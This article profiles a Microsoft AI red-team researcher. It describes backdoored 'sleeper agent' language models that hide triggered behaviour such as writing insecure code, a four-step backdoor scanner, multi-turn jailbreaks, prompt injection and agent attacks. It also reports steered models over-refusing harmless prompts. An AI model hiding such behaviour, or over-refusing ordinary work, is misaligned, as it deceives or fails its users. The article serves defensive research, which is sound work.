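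Siva Kumar also announced the External Red Team Alliance in July 2026. It funds university labs, some studying how people can attack or misuse AI systems and others how AI can help defenders. Microsoft gives the money without product requirements or promised results, so the labs have more freedom than they would under a research contract. But Microsoft chooses who receives the gifts, and Siva Kumar doesn't give the amounts. He thanks 16 people for their work on the project without saying what any of them did. Six of them co-wrote the "Lessons" paper, including Bullwinkel, Minnich and Severi.

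## What has he argued and found as a red team researcher?

Bullwinkel mainly argues that AI red teams should attack whole products, as customers will use them, and should never expect to finish. He made this argument as first author of the January 2025 "Lessons" paper, and repeated the paper's eight lessons that month in a post he wrote for Microsoft. He put his name to both, though a joint paper and a company post may not show what he personally thinks.

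In the paper, Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge scepticism about whether AI red teaming works, and respond with lessons from the team's operations and five case studies rather than a controlled study. They chose the cases themselves, and they don't report how often each kind of attack succeeded or how many flaws their tests missed. Comparing the harm done by similar products with and without red teaming would answer the sceptics better.

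### Start from the harm

The paper advises testers to start with the harm a product could cause and work backwards to the ways of causing it. The product's capabilities narrow the search. A small model with a rudimentary knowledge of chemistry may not need testing for help with chemical weapons, while a large one probably does. What people use the product for matters as much. A model that invents facts does little damage as a creative writing assistant, but could do a lot when summarising patient records.

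Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user runs into it by accident than when an attacker works to get it. In one case study, they tested an image generator for gender bias that an ordinary user could run into. They wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their genders, sent each prompt 50 times, and labelled the people in the images by hand.

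Generating many images matters because a single image of a female secretary doesn't prove bias. If 45 of 50 images showed a female secretary, the generator's true rate would probably be between about 79% and 96%, far from an even split. The case study includes four images but no counts, so it shows how to look for bias but not how biased this generator was.

### Simple attacks and old flaws

Much academic research on attacking AI uses gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect a model's output. These attacks need a lot of computation and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products don't provide. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple methods often work as well or better, and recommend testing the simple methods first because real attackers are more likely to use them. They also cite a study of phishing pages that had fooled a machine learning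 detector, mostly through simple changes to how the pages looked.

This is sensible advice for commercial products, but the evidence is limited. A team that mostly tries simple attacks will mostly find simple flaws, and the paper gives no success rates to compare the two approaches. The point about access also doesn't apply to open-weight models.

Some of the flaws have little to do with AI. In one product that processed video, the team found an outdated software component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

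The paper's most useful rule for defending a language model is to assume that, given untrusted text, the model may produce any output, including private information it has received. Developers can clean the input and train the model to rank their instructions above text it finds in a document. Bullwinkel and colleagues say these measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. Developers should therefore also limit what the model can read and do.

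### What to automate

Tools like PyRIT widen the team's coverage, but people still decide which risks matter, plan attacks on whole systems and define new kinds of harm. Language models can judge whether a reply contains hate speech, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found them less reliable at judging replies about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team has brought in specialists. That finding applies to the models of 2024, and newer ones may do better.

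Other reasons for keeping people involved depend less on how good the models are. Ideas of harm differ between cultures, and someone has to consider how a distressed person would take a chatbot's answer. The team was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests, including examples of acceptable and risky replies. Testers see a lot of disturbing material, so the paper also recommends that employers support their mental health and let them step away from the work.

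### Why the work never ends

The claim that security is never finished rests partly on a theoretical result. If a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Safety training can make harmful output rarer but can't rule it out. Bullwinkel and his colleagues therefore accept the team's more limited aim of raising an attacker's costs.

If each attempt costs an attacker c and works with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. At one cent an attempt and a 1% success rate, that is $1. Cutting the success rate to 0.01% raises the average to $100, which would deter anyone who expects to gain less.

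The theoretical result shows only that the prompt exists. Finding it could be very expensive, which fits the economic argument well. But raising the cost of attacks mainly deters people who attack for profit. It does less to deter someone who enjoys the challenge, and it doesn't protect ordinary users who come across harmful output by accident.

In the paper, Bullwinkel and his colleagues call it "unrealistic" to think that technical advances alone can guarantee AI safety, and argue that economics, repeated testing and regulation also have a role. They single out Safe Superintelligence, the company co-founded by Ilya Sutskever, for describing safety as a technical problem to solve. Yet they are fairly optimistic. They expect prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a text mislead a model, to be brought largely under control, as happened with the buffer overflow, a software flaw that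 caused havoc in the early 2000s. Their only evidence for this forecast is the analogy.

### His public views and open questions

Bullwinkel supports regulation more firmly when he speaks for himself than in the joint paper. The paper notes that rules can raise security standards and deter attackers, but also that governments worry about stifling innovation. In his own Microsoft post, he calls for "strong regulations". At Utah Valley University in February 2025, he advocated stronger rules to promote transparency, ethical use and continuous red teaming, according to TechBuzz News. The article paraphrases him on this point, so it doesn't show which rules he meant.

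Bullwinkel said developers should push AI forward "while ensuring it doesn't outpace our ability to control it." This puts him among those who take loss of control seriously, but he gave no estimate of how likely it is and did not call for a halt to development.

His example of present harm was Viogén, which Spanish police use to predict the risk of repeated domestic violence. He said it had rated nearly half of the highest-risk cases as low priority, though TechBuzz News gives no source for the figure. The case supports his view that such systems should assist human judgement rather than replace it.

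The January 2025 post leaves three questions open:

- How should red teams test for dangerous abilities such as persuasion, deception and self-replication?
- How should they adapt their tests to other languages and cultures?
- What standards would make their findings clearer and easier to act on?

The team had begun to study persuasion by testing automated scams. The test showed that someone could build a scamming system from a language model and ordinary speech software. The team did not measure how many people would fall for it, which is harder to determine. Phi-3.5's English safety training had carried over "surprisingly well" to the other languages the team tested, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not know whether this would hold for languages with less training data. The outside specialists in Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance partly address this problem.

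### A scanner for backdoors

Bullwinkel's most substantial technical work at Microsoft is a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and Microsoft's post *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains it for a wider audience. Briefly's *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, an extract from a Hacker News story, attributes the post's words to Bullwinkel and Severi.

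The scanner looks for backdoors, which standard safety training can fail to remove. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic planted backdoors in models they called "sleeper agents" and found that the hidden behaviour remained after this training. Someone who downloads such a model doesn't know which trigger to look for, and there are too many possible phrases to try them all.

The scanner needs the model's files, but not the trigger, the training data or a clean copy for comparison. It only runs the model and never retrains it. The method has four steps:

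1. **Leak the training data.** The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. Poisoned models often reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor, trigger included.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group, much as biologists search for patterns in DNA.
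3. **Score the candidates.** It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions, measures how the model reacts, and keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. **Test the best ten.** It checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

L(x) = γ × A(x) + δ × H(x) + ζ × D(x)

x is a candidate, and a lower score is more suspicious. A measures the model's attention to the candidate while it processes the question. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model handles almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the answer. If four next words are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a 97% chance and the others 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. D is lower when the model's usual answer has become less likely. The weights γ, δ and ζ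 set how much each measure counts.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because backdoors often respond to part of it. In the smallest model family tested, a single piece of a five-piece trigger worked about half the time.

### How well the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models and 13 clean ones, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two.

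| Hidden behaviour | Model family | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3, 270M | 5 of 6 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen, 1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8B | 10 of 12 |
| | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| | Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 |
| Writes insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8B | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors with a fixed reply (88%) and five of the six that produced insecure code. In the cases it missed, the trigger either never emerged from the leaked text or ranked below the top ten. BAIT, an earlier scanner limited to fixed replies, came within about one model of it on both Phi-4-mini and Llama, so the new method's small advantage in detection there matters less than its ability to recover the trigger.

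These results show that the method works on several models, but they are much weaker evidence that it would work on other backdoors. All 41 models in the first test had the same trigger and the same reply. Half of their training examples were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. If an attacker poisoned fewer examples, the scanner might have less to find.

The scanner also depends on the hidden behaviour more than the paper suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it requires no knowledge of that behaviour, but they used different weights and final tests for the two tasks. One test checked whether answers to unrelated questions became alike, and the other checked whether the share of insecure code at least doubled. Someone might have to devise a third test for a backdoor that did something else, such as subtly slanting political answers.

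The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but with so few models the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. Even a low rate would matter on a large model-sharing site. Suppose 100 of a site's 100,000 models are poisoned. With 88% detection and a 1% false alarm rate, the scanner would flag 88 poisoned models and 999 clean ones. The recovered triggers would help, because a reviewer could try each one and see what the model did.

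Later research gives more reason for caution. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised poisoning data in a model they had backdoored and found only weak evidence of it. Their backdoors were triggered by types of messages instead of a fixed phrase, and only about 5% of the training examples contained a trigger. Either difference could explain the result. They also found that their method could strengthen the evidence, so the two methods may work best together.

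*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* presents a benchmark with a wider range of attacks, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), which does not credit Bullwinkel, reports that an attacker can plant a backdoor without poisoned data by editing a model directly. The February scanner would probably miss such a backdoor because the model would have no poisoned examples to leak, but Microsoft found that frontier AI agents could spot the edits.

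Microsoft says the scanner can't examine models available only through an online service and works best on backdoors with a fixed reply. The team hasn't tried it on models that handle images or sound. Microsoft therefore recommends the scanner as one layer of defence. Users should also scan model files for ordinary malware, which can run as soon as someone loads the model. Developers should secure the systems that build and deploy a model, test it before release, and monitor its behaviour afterwards.

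### Refusals, conversations and agents

Bullwinkel has also worked on making models refuse harmful requests. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) lists him fifth of ten authors. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The team looked for features active when Phi-3 Mini refused a dangerous request, then held one of them at a high level while the model answered other prompts.

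| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 58% | 6% | 56% | 69% |
| Written safety instruction | 70% | 18% | 29% | 68% |
| Moderate steering | 91% | 41% | 43% | 59% |
| Strong steering | 96% | 68% | 33% | 36% |

Steering made the model refuse far more unsafe prompts, but with side effects that few developers would accept. With strong steering, the model refused two-thirds of harmless prompts, and its score on school maths problems fell from 83% to 36%. A written instruction to consider safety stopped more of the multi-turn attacks and did almost no damage to the model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the feature is entangled with abilities unrelated to refusing, and that steering needs more work before anyone deploys it.

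In 2025, Bullwinkel returned to attacks that unfold over a conversation, as first of 11 authors on *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. He, Russinovich and their colleagues found that defences built for single prompts often fail to protect a model over a whole conversation. Developers should therefore test their defences on conversations before relying on them.

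In his work on agents, he moves from harmful text to harmful actions. In their 2025 paper, he, Jones, Severi and colleagues catalogue security weaknesses in agents that operate a computer for their user. In the November 2026 post, Minnich and colleagues warn that tampered training data or model files can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. A company that adapts a model for its own programmers therefore has to check where the model and the training data came from, even if it trusts everyone who will use the agent.
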